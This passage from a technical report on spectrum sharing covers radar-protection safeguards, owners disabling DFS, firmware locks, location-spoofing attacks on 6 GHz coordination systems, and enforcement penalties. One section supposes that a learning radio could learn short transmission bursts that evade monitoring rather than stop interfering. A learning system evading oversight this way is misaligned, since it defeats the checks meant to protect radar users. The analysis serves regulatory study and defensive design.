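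3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes mobile network specifications, has worked on the same problem from the technical side. It studied the use of learned models in the radio link to compress a phone's reports about signal quality, choose the direction of a radio beam, and locate the phone. The study treats monitoring as part of a model's normal operation. If a model performs badly, the network or the phone can turn it off, switch to another model, or fall back to a conventional method.

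Such monitoring of beam predictions is fairly simple. The model predicts which beam will be strongest, and the phone measures the beams from time to time to check how often the model was right. An update that makes the predictions worse can show up within minutes of normal use. Testing the updated model before release is harder, because a phone traditionally passes its conformance tests once per design, and 3GPP has had to consider how to handle models that change after that.

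The hotel's access point could use the same kind of monitoring for its data rate, but not for protecting the radar, because it never receives a correct answer to compare with its own. To fix this, the airport could install a small transmitter that sends known test pulses on a schedule. The access point would count the pulses it detected and return to its previous firmware or weights if the count fell. This would have revealed a complete failure like the one in 2008 within a day, without waiting for interference with the radar, but only if the update left the counter working.

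## Guarding against owners who disable the limits and signals that deceive the radio

Manufacturers have disabled radar detection by accident, but some owners have done it on purpose. An owner has physical access to the radio for years and may benefit from removing its limits. A stranger can't easily change the software but can send false signals that cause an unmodified radio to make the wrong decision. Locking the software helps stop owners from removing the limits but does little against false signals.

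### Why operators set their radios to Brazil

Early 5 GHz devices had a menu of countries, so that manufacturers could sell one product everywhere. Choosing "USA" turned DFS on. Sanders and colleagues report that word spread quickly among operators that a device performed better if they chose another country, such as Brazil. With DFS off, the device skipped the 60-second check and never left a channel to avoid radar.

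Owners were probably most tempted to disable the radar detector where doing so caused the most harm. The mountains around San Juan are in direct view of the weather radar, so a working detector there would have kept forcing networks off the radar's channel.

Some operators also swapped their devices' flat antennas for dishes to reach customers in canyons and on mountaintops. The supplied antennas met a legal limit of 23 dB of gain. A dish with 30 dB of gain puts about five times as much power into its beam, and over a clear path the signal reaches 2.2 times as far. If an access point uses the same dish to detect radar, it also receives radar signals from that direction more strongly, which partly offsets the added interference. But a dish on a client only adds interference, because the client has no detector.

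Other owners retuned devices certified for a neighbouring band, where the FCC doesn't require DFS, to transmit in the radar's band. According to the summary of the FCC's 2014 order (Federal Register, 2014), most of the interference cases the agency had investigated involved devices retuned this way or devices whose DFS was off. The summary gives no count, but it suggests that better test pulses alone would have prevented only a minority of cases.

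In certification tests, FCC laboratory staff generally did not check the lower menus for a command such as "turn DFS off" or try the device with a foreign country code. NTIA's engineers did both in later retests and reported the problems they found. A certifier could test the worst combination of settings that an owner can reach.

### Locking the country code and the software

The FCC told manufacturers to lock the country code in devices sold in the United States. Manufacturers also fitted unusual antenna connectors, which make it harder to attach another antenna, though anyone can buy matching parts.

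The 2014 order requires manufacturers to secure the software in every unlicensed device in these 5 GHz bands, so that nobody can reprogram it to operate outside its certified limits or without DFS. The requirement also covers client devices, which an owner might otherwise turn into access points. Operators may not use a device in the DFS bands unless its DFS is working.

The FCC let manufacturers choose the lock but required them to describe it in the application for certification. A similar rule, eCFR's *Software defined radios* (2005), gives electronic signatures as one possible method, in which the radio refuses to load any software that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Some commenters wanted radios to shut down if they detected tampering, but the FCC thought this unnecessary because it expected the locks to be effective.

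A lock can be useful even if experts can break it, because replacing signed software takes far more skill than choosing Brazil from a menu did. But a new lock doesn't affect older devices or illegal imports. Sanders and colleagues write that violations were most common in the early years and still happen occasionally. They don't separate the effect of the locks from the effect of suspending new certifications, which also made the industry more careful.

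### The dispute over open-source software

Locks also stop owners from making harmless changes. Open-source software, which anyone may read and modify, was already common in radios when Cisco asked the FCC in 2005 to clarify how its rules applied. Some open-source licences require a company that modifies the code to publish its version, which could include the code that enforces the radio's limits.

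In its 2007 ruling, the FCC said that manufacturers of software-defined radios should not publish the distinctive parts of their security measures if this would make them easier to defeat. A radio that depended wholly on open-source elements would have a "high burden to demonstrate that it is sufficiently secure". The ruling still allowed open-source software, which manufacturers could combine with separate, private security features. The FCC treated secrecy as a protection, but a well-designed signature check doesn't need secret code, because an attacker who has read all of the code still can't produce a valid signature without the key.

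The argument intensified in 2015, when the FCC's laboratory, applying the 2014 order, asked manufacturers how they prevented "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT", an open-source replacement for the software on home routers. In July the FCC also proposed that manufacturers prevent certified equipment from running unapproved software that controls its radio, according to an article republished by the prpl Foundation (2015). The article pointed out that the easiest option for a manufacturer in a hurry would be to lock the whole router.

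Developers feared for router security as well as their hobby. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that open-source router software is often more secure than the manufacturer's because volunteers keep fixing it. More than 1,000 people commented through EFF's website. Dave Täht, who worked on reducing network delays, and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, wrote to the FCC with other engineers. In their letter, which appears in Media Alliance's *Electronic Labeling for Wireless Devices* (2015), they noted that hundreds of millions of certified routers had severe software flaws.

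The engineers wanted the FCC to require more openness. The letter, as reproduced at LWN, argues that owners must be able to inspect a system to know that it complies, and cites Volkswagen, whose cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports open-source projects, the letter proposed making manufacturers publish the complete source code of their radio software.

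The FCC was worried about owners, some of whom it had found removing a working safeguard, and a lock addresses that problem. The engineers were worried about manufacturers who make mistakes or cheat, and published code would help outsiders catch them. It might have exposed the firmware faults that accidentally disabled DFS. A manufacturer can do both by letting everyone read software that only it can sign. The main disagreement was over whether owners could install their own versions.

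In November 2015 the FCC revised its guidance and removed the reference to DD-WRT. According to iFixit, Julius Knapp, the head of the FCC's engineering office, wrote that the agency had not meant to block all open-source modifications. The revised guidance covered only changes that would take a device out of compliance.

The router maker TP-Link soon showed why developers had been worried when it blocked owners from making any software changes, even harmless ones. It was repairing routers it had sold with a user setting that, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*, allowed too much power on certain Wi-Fi channels. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) reports that the FCC thought the block went too far. TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers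 and chip makers so that owners could install other software while the radio stayed within its limits.

That agreement bound only TP-Link, but it showed that the FCC would accept a locked radio inside an otherwise open router. High Tech Forum's *FCC Clarifies the Ask for Wi-Fi Routers* suggests putting the code that controls the radio in memory that is hard to modify and having that code enforce the power limits. A learning radio needs a similar enforcer.

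The same division would suit the hotel's access point. The weights it learns every night can't carry the manufacturer's signature, because the manufacturer has never seen them. If the lock covers the detector, the rule checker and the enforcer, the weights can stay outside it. The hotel's owner could then replace the whole learned part with open-source software, and the access point would still move off the radar's channel.

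### Signals that deceive an unmodified radio

A radio with perfect locks still depends on information from outside. Different kinds of false information can defeat sensing, coordinators or learned limits:

| What is false | Safeguard it defeats | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that imitates an incumbent | Sensing | The radio leaves a free channel |
| A signal that disguises an incumbent | Sensing, especially by a learned detector | The radio transmits over the incumbent |
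| The radio's location | Spectrum coordinator | The radio uses too much power, or stops |
| Reports from other sensors | Pooled sensing and coordinators that use sensors | Either error |
| Training data | Limits that the radio has learned | The error continues after the attack ends |

A policy reasoner inside the radio doesn't solve the problem, because it takes its evidence on trust.

### False locations at 6 GHz

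The best experimental evidence concerns location. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Threat Analysis and Practical Attacks on Automated Frequency Coordination Systems*, tested four commercial 6 GHz access points from different manufacturers. Two worked out their position from satellite signals and two from nearby Wi-Fi networks. All four encrypted their messages to the AFC system and obeyed its answers, as the rules require.

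The researchers sent false positioning signals in a controlled setting where the signals could not affect other equipment. The attack worked on all four access points. When an access point calculated that it was in rural Texas, the AFC system allowed it the maximum power of 36 dBm on every channel available in the United States. Encryption didn't help because the location was already wrong before it was encrypted.

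Suppose the correct limit at the access point's true location is 10 dBm, which keeps interference at a microwave dish 6 dB below the receiver's noise. At 36 dBm:

increase in power = 36 − 10 = 26 dB

I/N = −6 + 26 = +20 dB

The interference is then 100 times the noise and about 400 times the limit. In a simulation of Manhattan, Dong and colleagues found that one access point at full power could affect 17 microwave receivers. The access points didn't check again until their permission expired, so a false location could remain in effect for up to 24 hours after the false signal stopped.

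A false location can also silence a radio. When the researchers made an access point report a position in China, the AFC system returned no channels and the access point stopped transmitting at 6 GHz. False time signals could have the same effect.

Dong and colleagues favour a simple defence called geofencing. Access points seldom move, so the manufacturer's cloud service can record where each one was installed and suspend it if it later reports a different location. This needs no new hardware, and one of the manufacturers told them it was considering the idea. The owner would have to update the record after a genuine move, and a false location during installation would put the fence in the wrong place.

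An access point could also compare its satellite position with its Wi-Fi position, which would force an attacker to falsify both. But it might then lose service whenever one source is missing or the two disagree. Checking whether the satellite signals come from overhead usually requires extra antennas. If a building has several access points, neighbouring ones could compare positions using software alone. Dong and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of each defence but don't measure how often it would detect an attack.

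If access points had to renew their permissions every hour instead of every day, a false location would last an hour instead of a day, but the servers would have to answer 24 times as many requests. On the researchers' own copy of an open-source AFC server, one request took about eight seconds on average in large US cities, and when they sent very many at once, a large share went unanswered. An attacker who overloaded such a server could therefore stop access points from transmitting even if they had received no false signal.

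### False reports from other sensors

Coordinators at 3.5 GHz rely on coastal sensors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security* requires secure links between sensors, coordinators and base stations, and coordinators must refuse service to uncertified devices. As at 6 GHz, secure links stop outsiders from altering a report on the way, but a compromised sensor can still send a false one.

Networks that pool their own readings face the same threat. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *When Machine Learning Meets Spectrum Sharing Security*, describe falsified reports and imitated incumbents as the two classic attacks on sensing. How many false reports an attacker needs depends on how the network combines them. Suppose ten nodes report, and the network treats a channel as occupied if at least k of them detect an incumbent. If honest nodes are always right:

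false reports needed to invent an incumbent = k

false reports needed to hide an incumbent = 11 − k

In a network of ten nodes, requiring more reports to close a channel makes it harder for dishonest nodes to fake a station but easier for them to hide a real one. If one report is enough, a single dishonest node can keep the network off the channel, but all ten would have to lie to hide a real station. If six reports are necessary, faking a station takes six dishonest nodes and hiding one takes five.

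Honest nodes are sometimes wrong, which helps the attacker. If only four nodes can receive a weak station and the network requires three reports, two dishonest nodes among those four can hide it. The network could give less weight to nodes that often disagree with the rest, but if nine nodes are behind a building and a tenth has a clear view of the television tower, this would discount the node that is right.

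### Learned detectors and corrupted training data

A small, carefully designed disturbance can also make a neural network detector misclassify a signal. Adding the disturbance to a computer file is easier than getting it to a receiver through the air. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) reports over-the-air attacks on detectors that turn radio signals into images and search them for drones. The researchers designed the disturbance as a radio signal from the start so that they could transmit it.

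*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) tests an attack on networks that classify the jamming signals a radar receives. Real military recordings are secret, so the researchers generated their own data and evaluated the attack on 1,000 simulated signals. The two studies give good reason to test a learned DFS detector against deliberate deception, but neither shows how often an attack on such a detector would succeed. The random bursts in the certification test don't measure this either, because they aren't designed to fool a particular network.

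Corrupted training data can do longer-lasting damage. If the access point's manufacturer retrains one model on data from many buildings, false data from a few of them could affect every unit. Repeating the DFS test before each release would catch a model that had become worse in general, but it could miss one that fails only on a pattern the test doesn't include.

A radio that learns on site can be misled by signals from its immediate neighbours. If someone near the hotel imitates radar every evening, the access point loses data each time its detector responds. A learner that can only rank channels will start to avoid the affected ones, which slows the guests' connections but doesn't harm the radar. If it can also decide how often to listen, it may learn to listen less, and would then miss the real radar even after the imitator had left.

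### The price of caution

Imitating an incumbent's signal does not directly harm real incumbents. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) distinguishes selfish imitators, who drive others away to have the channel to themselves, from malicious ones, who only want to stop others from using it. Under DFS, a burst that lasts a fraction of a second closes a channel for at least 30 minutes, so an imitator can stay silent most of the time and is hard to locate.

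Attackers may be able to make devices change channel without imitating a radar. DFS relies on a message in which the access point tells its clients to change channel, and *PHY and MAC Layer Security in 802.11 Networks* describes how a stranger can forge it. In *Availability analysis of SURFwireless*, van Brakel (2019) measured the effect of such forgeries on devices connected to a university Wi-Fi service. Authenticating these messages would stop the forgeries but not an imitated radar.

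It is uncertain how often anyone imitates a radar signal outside experiments. Field cases of changed country codes, replaced antennas and retuned radios are documented because they disturbed radars and investigators traced them. An imitated radar signal would leave little trace, because the network would change channel as it should and its owner would probably assume that the radar was real.

The obvious defence against false radar detections is to require more evidence before the radios leave the channel. Suppose three sensors each detect a real radar's sweep 90% of the time, and their misses are independent. If any one sensor can make the radios leave, the network detects 99.9% of sweeps. If two must agree, it detects 97.2%, and if all three must agree, only 72.9%. Requiring two to agree protects against one faulty or dishonest sensor with a modest loss in detection. It protects much less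 against a false signal sent through the air, which can reach all three sensors in the hotel at once.

Sensors in different buildings would be harder to fool, but a real radar might reach only some of them. A coordinator could confirm where the airport's weather radar is and which channel it uses, but it could not rule out a military radar on another channel, since the government keeps some of those signals secret. Radars could add a signature to their pulses, but DFS had to work without changes to the radars. US rules also forbid the access point from keeping a record of the real radar's pulses for comparison.

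The access point therefore has to leave its channel whenever its detector finds something that looks like radar, and the hotel needs other channels to carry its traffic. In the United States, 355 MHz of the 5 GHz spectrum requires DFS and 225 MHz doesn't. Someone imitating radar could deny the hotel about 60% of its 5 GHz spectrum, and guests might notice films loading more slowly in the evening. That loss is acceptable to protect aircraft. On a network that carries emergency calls or controls machinery, losing the channel could itself be dangerous, so its designers would need a fallback that imitated radar can't shut down.

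## Finding and sanctioning radios that interfere after deployment

Some radios interfere despite the safeguards, because of a faulty update, an owner's alterations or a gap in the rules. The regulator then has to notice the interference, find the transmitter, work out which device is responsible and why, stop it, and decide whether to punish anyone. This process, called ex post enforcement, has mostly been used when certification fails, but it could also replace part of certification, which would let manufacturers sell radios whose behaviour laboratories cannot predict.

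### Tracing interference in San Juan

Carroll and colleagues, the NTIA engineers who went to San Juan in March 2009, describe the search in detail. Strong interference blacks out narrow wedges, called strobes, on a weather radar's display, and the San Juan radar had them in ten directions. Weaker interference is probably harder to notice, since it can hide faint echoes without leaving an obvious mark.

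A strobe shows the direction of a transmitter but not its distance. The radar's beam is about 0.55 degrees wide, which is roughly 100 metres across at a distance of ten kilometres. Sanders and colleagues point out that one strong transmitter can also cause several strobes, because some of its signal enters through the sides of the dish.

The engineers first checked the radar itself by partly dismantling the receiver and feeding test signals into it. The first amplifier worked normally up to −20 dBm, far above the power arriving from outside, so overload was not the cause. They then recorded the interference at three points inside the receiver and found that the timing of the interference matched the data packets of 5 GHz network devices. The radar couldn't observe the weather during these tests, so the engineers worked quickly and finished on the second day.

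Finding the devices took the rest of the two weeks. The engineers and a local FCC agent searched towers and rooftops and recorded each device's manufacturer, model, FCC identification number and, where possible, software version. FCC staff later found such searches much easier when they could read the network names that access points broadcast, so they assembled equipment to do this. As an immediate remedy, operators manually moved their devices off the radar's frequency, which Carroll and colleagues say defeats the purpose of DFS.

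The hotel is two kilometres from its radar, where the beam is about 19 metres wide, so a strobe would point almost exactly at the building. But a transmitter that keeps changing frequency is much harder to trace than one that stays on the same frequency. If the hotel's access point used the radar's channel only during its three or four random ten-second visits a day, an inspector who waited outside for eight hours would observe about one visit on average and have a 30% chance of observing none. The access point also adjusts its weights every night, so a bench test the next day might not reproduce the fault. Investigators would need the kind of decision log that Chapin and Lehr proposed and a copy of the weights in use when the interference occurred.

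### An explanation that turned out to be wrong

Investigators can identify the right transmitter but be wrong about how it causes the interference. *NTIA Case Study* (Sanders, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) describes an investigation of 5G base stations that disturbed air traffic control radars in a neighbouring band. The lead author had worked on dozens of interference cases over more than 45 years. The base stations were clearly involved, and the engineers suspected a routine mechanism, but they disproved that explanation when they set out to test it.

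The interference was caused by a switch inside the radar that selects between antenna beams. Switching a steady signal on and off spreads its power over nearby frequencies, and the switch was doing this to the 5G signal, pushing some of its power into the radar's band. The engineers had never seen this mechanism before. When they put a filter in front of the switch, the interference in the radar's band fell sharply. In a laboratory test, the same kind of switch spread a single-frequency signal across a wide range of frequencies.

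The interference to the radar therefore came mainly from power that the 5G operator transmitted in its own licensed band. An inspector who switched off the base station and saw the interference stop would have found the right transmitter. But a fine for stray emissions in the radar's band would have punished the operator for something that wasn't the main cause. A system that penalises radios automatically could make the same mistake much faster.

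### Warnings, fines and repeat offenders

Sanders and colleagues list 53 FCC enforcement actions related to DFS between January 2007 and September 2019:

| Kind of action | Number |
|---|---|
| Warning about unauthorised operation | 17 |
| Proposed fine | 17 |
| Order to pay a fine | 9 |
| Settlement | 7 |
| Decision on a request for reconsideration | 2 |
| General letter about 5 GHz interference | 1 |

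These actions involve only 36 companies, because one case can lead to a warning, a proposed fine and an order to pay. Puerto Rico accounts for 22 of them, including all four from 2019, ten years after the San Juan investigation. The list can't show how often radios interfere, because the FCC publishes only completed investigations that led to public action.

In one Utah case, more than three years passed between the inspection that ended the interference and the order to pay a fine. Lung, a broadcast engineer, describes how FCC and FAA staff traced interference with Salt Lake City's weather radar to an internet provider called Rapidwave in October 2010. They confirmed the source within a day of locating the signal. The transmitter had no working DFS, and Rapidwave had added a high-gain dish. The company changed frequency during the inspection. The FCC proposed a $25,000 fine in July 2011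 and issued the order to pay in February 2014.

A fine deters a company that only weighs costs if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rules. Suppose an illegal setup earns an extra $6,000 a year. A $25,000 fine then deters only if the company has more than a 24% chance of paying it each year. Sanders and colleagues report that a few operators kept breaking the rules after the FCC caught and fined them. The FCC ordered Ayustar, a San Juan company, to pay a fine in January 2010 and proposed another in July 2011.

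Most operators can end the interference in minutes by changing channels. If one refuses, the FCC needs a federal judge's order to seize the equipment, and US marshals typically carry out the order. Lung compares removing interference from a large city to "whack-a-mole", because a new source appears as soon as inspectors have dealt with the last one.

Audits could find faulty devices before anyone complains, but NTIA's handful of tests on shop-bought devices each year is unlikely to catch many. If 2% of certified models had lost their radar detection, five tests would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. To audit learning radios, inspectors would also have to borrow units that had been in use for months, because a new unit from a shop has not yet learned anything from its surroundings. Sanders and colleagues conclude that this kind of sharing needs government spending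 on test facilities and trained engineers for as long as the devices are in use.

### Certifying only that a radio obeys a command to stop

Woyach argues that regulators demand so much proof before sale because enforcement takes days to years, far too long to control a radio that changes channel every few seconds. If enforcement were fast and automatic, a laboratory would only have to check that a radio stops transmitting on command and stays silent for the required time. Manufacturers could then choose any method of finding free channels.

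A database issues the radio a token that lets it look for free channels for a limited time. If someone traces interference to the radio, the next token requires it to stop transmitting on every band it uses for a set period, which Woyach calls "spectrum jail". This resembles a time-limited lease, except that the regulator sets the length of the silence to make interference unprofitable. The network behind one building could then go on sale, and its operator would have a reason to spread out the nodes.

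The scheme needs a home band, where the radio can transmit without looking for incumbents. This could be an ordinary unlicensed band. Divide time into equal steps and let:

- p be the fraction of steps in which the incumbent is active
- c be the chance of catching a radio when it transmits over the incumbent
- L be the average length of the penalty, in steps
- h be the capacity of the home band, if the shared band has a capacity of 1

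A cheating radio transmits in both bands all the time and never checks for the incumbent. It delivers 1 + h units of data in each step on the air. For every such step, it spends an average of L × p × c steps in silence. This gives:

average data when cheating = (1 + h) / (1 + L × p × c)

average data using only the home band = h

The radio does better by staying in its home band if:

L > 1 / (p × c × h)

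Suppose the incumbent is active 20% of the time, the regulator catches 80% of violations, and the home band is as large as the shared one. Then the penalty length L must exceed 1 / (0.2 × 0.8 × 1) = 6.25 steps. A cheating radio averages 1.11 units per step with a five-step penalty, slightly more than the 1 unit it gets from the home band, and 0.77 with a ten-step penalty. If the regulator catches 1% of violations, the penalty must exceed 500 steps.

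The condition does not depend on how well the radio detects incumbents. A radio with a poor detector earns more by leaving the shared band than by cheating, so the regulator doesn't have to test the detector. But it must know what fraction of violations it catches, which seems hard to estimate, judging by San Juan.

The penalty must be longer when a radio can gain more by cheating. In the example, the minimum penalty rises to about 12 steps if the radio can cheat in ten shared bands at once. The penalty must also affect something the radio's designer cares about. Being silenced may hardly matter to a battery-powered sensor that sends little data, so Woyach proposes making such a radio use up energy during its penalty.

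### Wrongful convictions and quiet incumbents

A penalty also harms honest radios when the regulator blames them for someone else's interference. Suppose an honest radio spends 10% of each step checking for the incumbent and transmits only when the shared band is free. With the same 20% incumbent activity, it delivers 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 units there and 1.72 in total. The table shows what remains after penalties, where the percentages are the chance of a wrongful conviction in each step when the incumbent is active:

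| Average penalty | Cheating radio | Honest radio, 1% | Honest radio, 10% | Home band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.77 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 130 steps | 0.09 | 1.37 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

If penalties were long and often imposed by mistake, a radio that followed the rules would do better to stay in its home band. The incumbent would still be protected, but the shared band would go unused whenever the incumbent wasn't transmitting, which is the waste that sharing was supposed to end.

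The regulator might need such a long penalty to protect an incumbent that is rarely active, because a cheating radio would seldom collide with that incumbent and so would seldom be punished. If the incumbent is active only 1% of the time, the minimum penalty in the example is 125 steps, and it grows without limit as activity approaches zero. Woyach suggests that regulators set a minimum level of activity below which the scheme doesn't guarantee protection, a "use it or lose it" rule. This would suit a company that holds idle spectrum but not an emergency service. For emergency services, Woyach suggests either a beacon that signals all other radios to return to their home bands or a band of their own.

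If radios have no home band, there may be no penalty that deters cheating. Suppose the incumbent is active 90% of the time, so an honest radio that spends 10% of its time checking gets only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 units per step. If the regulator catches 80% of violations but also convicts honest radios 10% of the time, honest radios receive one-eighth as many penalties as cheating radios. But they also deliver less than one-eighth as much data per step between penalties, so a longer penalty can't make honesty the better choice. A radio with a home band could use that band instead.

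Incumbents can also abuse the system by reporting interference that never happened in order to drive out a newcomer. Woyach proposes attaching a small burden to each report, such as a short penalty for the incumbent, but if the burden is too great, incumbents won't report real interference either.

Combined interference from several radios, which may not be any one radio's fault, is a bigger gap. Woyach offers only a simple first model of it and leaves most of the problem to later work.

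### Why Woyach prefers lost service to fines

Fines require a billing system and a lasting link between each radio and someone's bank account. A database that can already identify radios and switch them off could instead stop an offending radio from transmitting for a period, which requires neither.

The right fine is also harder to calculate. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on how much data a radio gains by cheating, but the value of that data depends on customers, prices and competition. In one of Woyach's models, uncertainty about prices adds to uncertainty about service. If the two are independent and equally large, the fine has to be about 41% higher than a penalty based on service alone to deter the same share of offenders. A higher fine also means that honest users pay more when the regulator convicts them by mistake.

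Companies may treat a fine as a price. Woyach compares this to parents who treat a nursery's late fee as the price of an extra hour of childcare. A profitable internet provider could similarly pay the fines and keep interfering with a radar. Cutting off the radio's service would take away the benefit the provider is paying for, but it would also affect everyone who uses the radio, including hotel guests who have done nothing wrong.

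### Whether a learning radio would respond

Woyach assumes that a radio rationally maximises its long-run average reward, and does not test the scheme on radios that learn by trial and error. Radios that learn this way usually discount later rewards, which limits how much a penalty can influence them.

Take the hotel's access point, which earns 10 points per ten-second step on the radar's channel and 6 on the next best. With a discount of 0.9, staying on the other channel forever is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 points. Now suppose the authority has a chance q of catching it in each step on the radar's channel, and then silences it permanently:

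value of using the radar's channel = 10 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − q))

This drops below 60 only if q exceeds about 7.4%. Even with the harshest possible penalty, the authority would have to catch the access point within about two and a quarter minutes on average. With a discount of 0.999, it would have about four hours, but the search in San Juan took two weeks. For this learner, a longer penalty can't make up for a low chance of detection, as it can in Woyach's condition.

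The access point also has to connect the penalty with the choice that caused it. Under the SARSA rule, each reward changes the estimate for the most recent action. If the command to stop arrives an hour late, while the access point is on a harmless channel, the access point learns to avoid that channel instead. If the manufacturer pauses learning during the silence, the access point may learn nothing. The command would have to include the time and channel of the violation so the software could apply the penalty to the right choice in its log.

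Even when penalties are prompt, a radio can learn to evade detection instead of learning not to interfere. Suppose the monitoring equipment detects only transmissions longer than a second. A learner that tries many patterns could settle on shorter bursts on the radar's channel, because these earn a reward without a penalty. Woyach recognises that less harmful interference is harder to catch and therefore needs a longer penalty, but this learner would never receive one because the equipment would not detect its bursts.

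Penalties may work better on the people responsible for a radio than on the radio itself. Under US rules, whoever operates an unlicensed device must correct any harmful interference or stop using it, so the FCC would first contact the hotel. But the hotel may only have plugged in a certified product, unlike an operator who chooses to set the country to Brazil. The manufacturer decides what earns a reward, how much the access point explores and which parts can change. It is also more likely than the access point to act on a penalty that arrives months later. The FCC has settled DFS cases with equipment makers, including Motorola in 2010. But a manufacturer could argue that a single unit went wrong because of unusual conditions in one hotel, and the FCC would struggle to show otherwise without the log and the old weights.

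### Services that cannot wait for a penalty

A penalty, like a lapsed lease, can't undo harm that has already happened. Airport weather radars detect wind shear, which contributed to at least 32 accidents and incidents between 1964 and 1986, according to figures that Carroll and colleagues cite. More than 600 people died in them. If interference from a hotel's access point hides a sudden downdraught while an aircraft is landing, shutting off the access point the next day is too late to protect the people on board.

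Rocket launches leave even less time, because safety officers need to know at once if a rocket is heading somewhere dangerous. At Cape Canaveral, they watch predictions of where the rocket would fall, which computers update about ten times a second from radar and other tracking data.

For such services, a regulator has to block the transmission before it happens. Penalties can still give operators a reason to keep the safeguards working.

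### Automated enforcement in simulation

*From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* proposes a faster and more transparent process. Its software adds up the interference that all operators cause at each incumbent. If the total exceeds a limit minus a safety margin, the software suspends the largest contributor, then the next largest, until the rest are within the limit. It records each operator's contribution, the limit that applied, whether the operator would have complied alone and whether it was suspended. When interference is combined, an operator could use this record to see why the software suspended it and not a neighbour.

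In the paper's simulations, protection was 100% when no operator's frequencies overlapped with an incumbent's, and between 99.47% and 99.92% with ordinary overlap. It fell to 90% when a powerful transmitter within about two kilometres used the incumbent's frequencies.

These percentages depend heavily on the limits chosen for the incumbents. The limit for weather radars was −30 dBm (a thousandth of a milliwatt). In one check, a jammer about 100 metres from the radar produced −51 dBm and counted as compliant. Even if that power were spread over 50 MHz, each megahertz would contain about 100,000 times the −118 dBm that NTIA's engineers calculated as tolerable for a 5 GHz radar. The paper describes its limits as reference values, not estimates of what real systems tolerate.

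A second experiment compared ways of responding to a violation. When the software suspended only the largest contributors, protection was 100% and 89.43% of operators kept their access. When it refused everyone as soon as the total exceeded the limit, reported protection was 99.91% and 99.53% of operators kept their access. With a stricter limit, the same method refused every operator, and the paper reports 0% protection. Both protection figures for this method are puzzling, because operators that may not transmit can't interfere. They apparently count violations before the refusal takes effect, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method protects incumbents better.

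The software took an average of 0.028 milliseconds to detect a violation and decide what to do when there was one operator, and 1.682 milliseconds when there were 500. These times cover only calculations within one program. The paper lists network delays, monitoring hardware, the regulator's systems and human procedures among the things it did not measure. It also did not establish whether the suspensions are fair, whether operators could manipulate them, or whether people affected by a decision could contest it.

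The simulation's software also starts with each operator's location, power and frequency. Investigators in San Juan spent two weeks collecting that kind of information. The software could suspend the hotel's access point within milliseconds if the access point reported its channel correctly. If the report was wrong or missing, someone would still have to notice the strobe on the radar's display and search for the transmitter.
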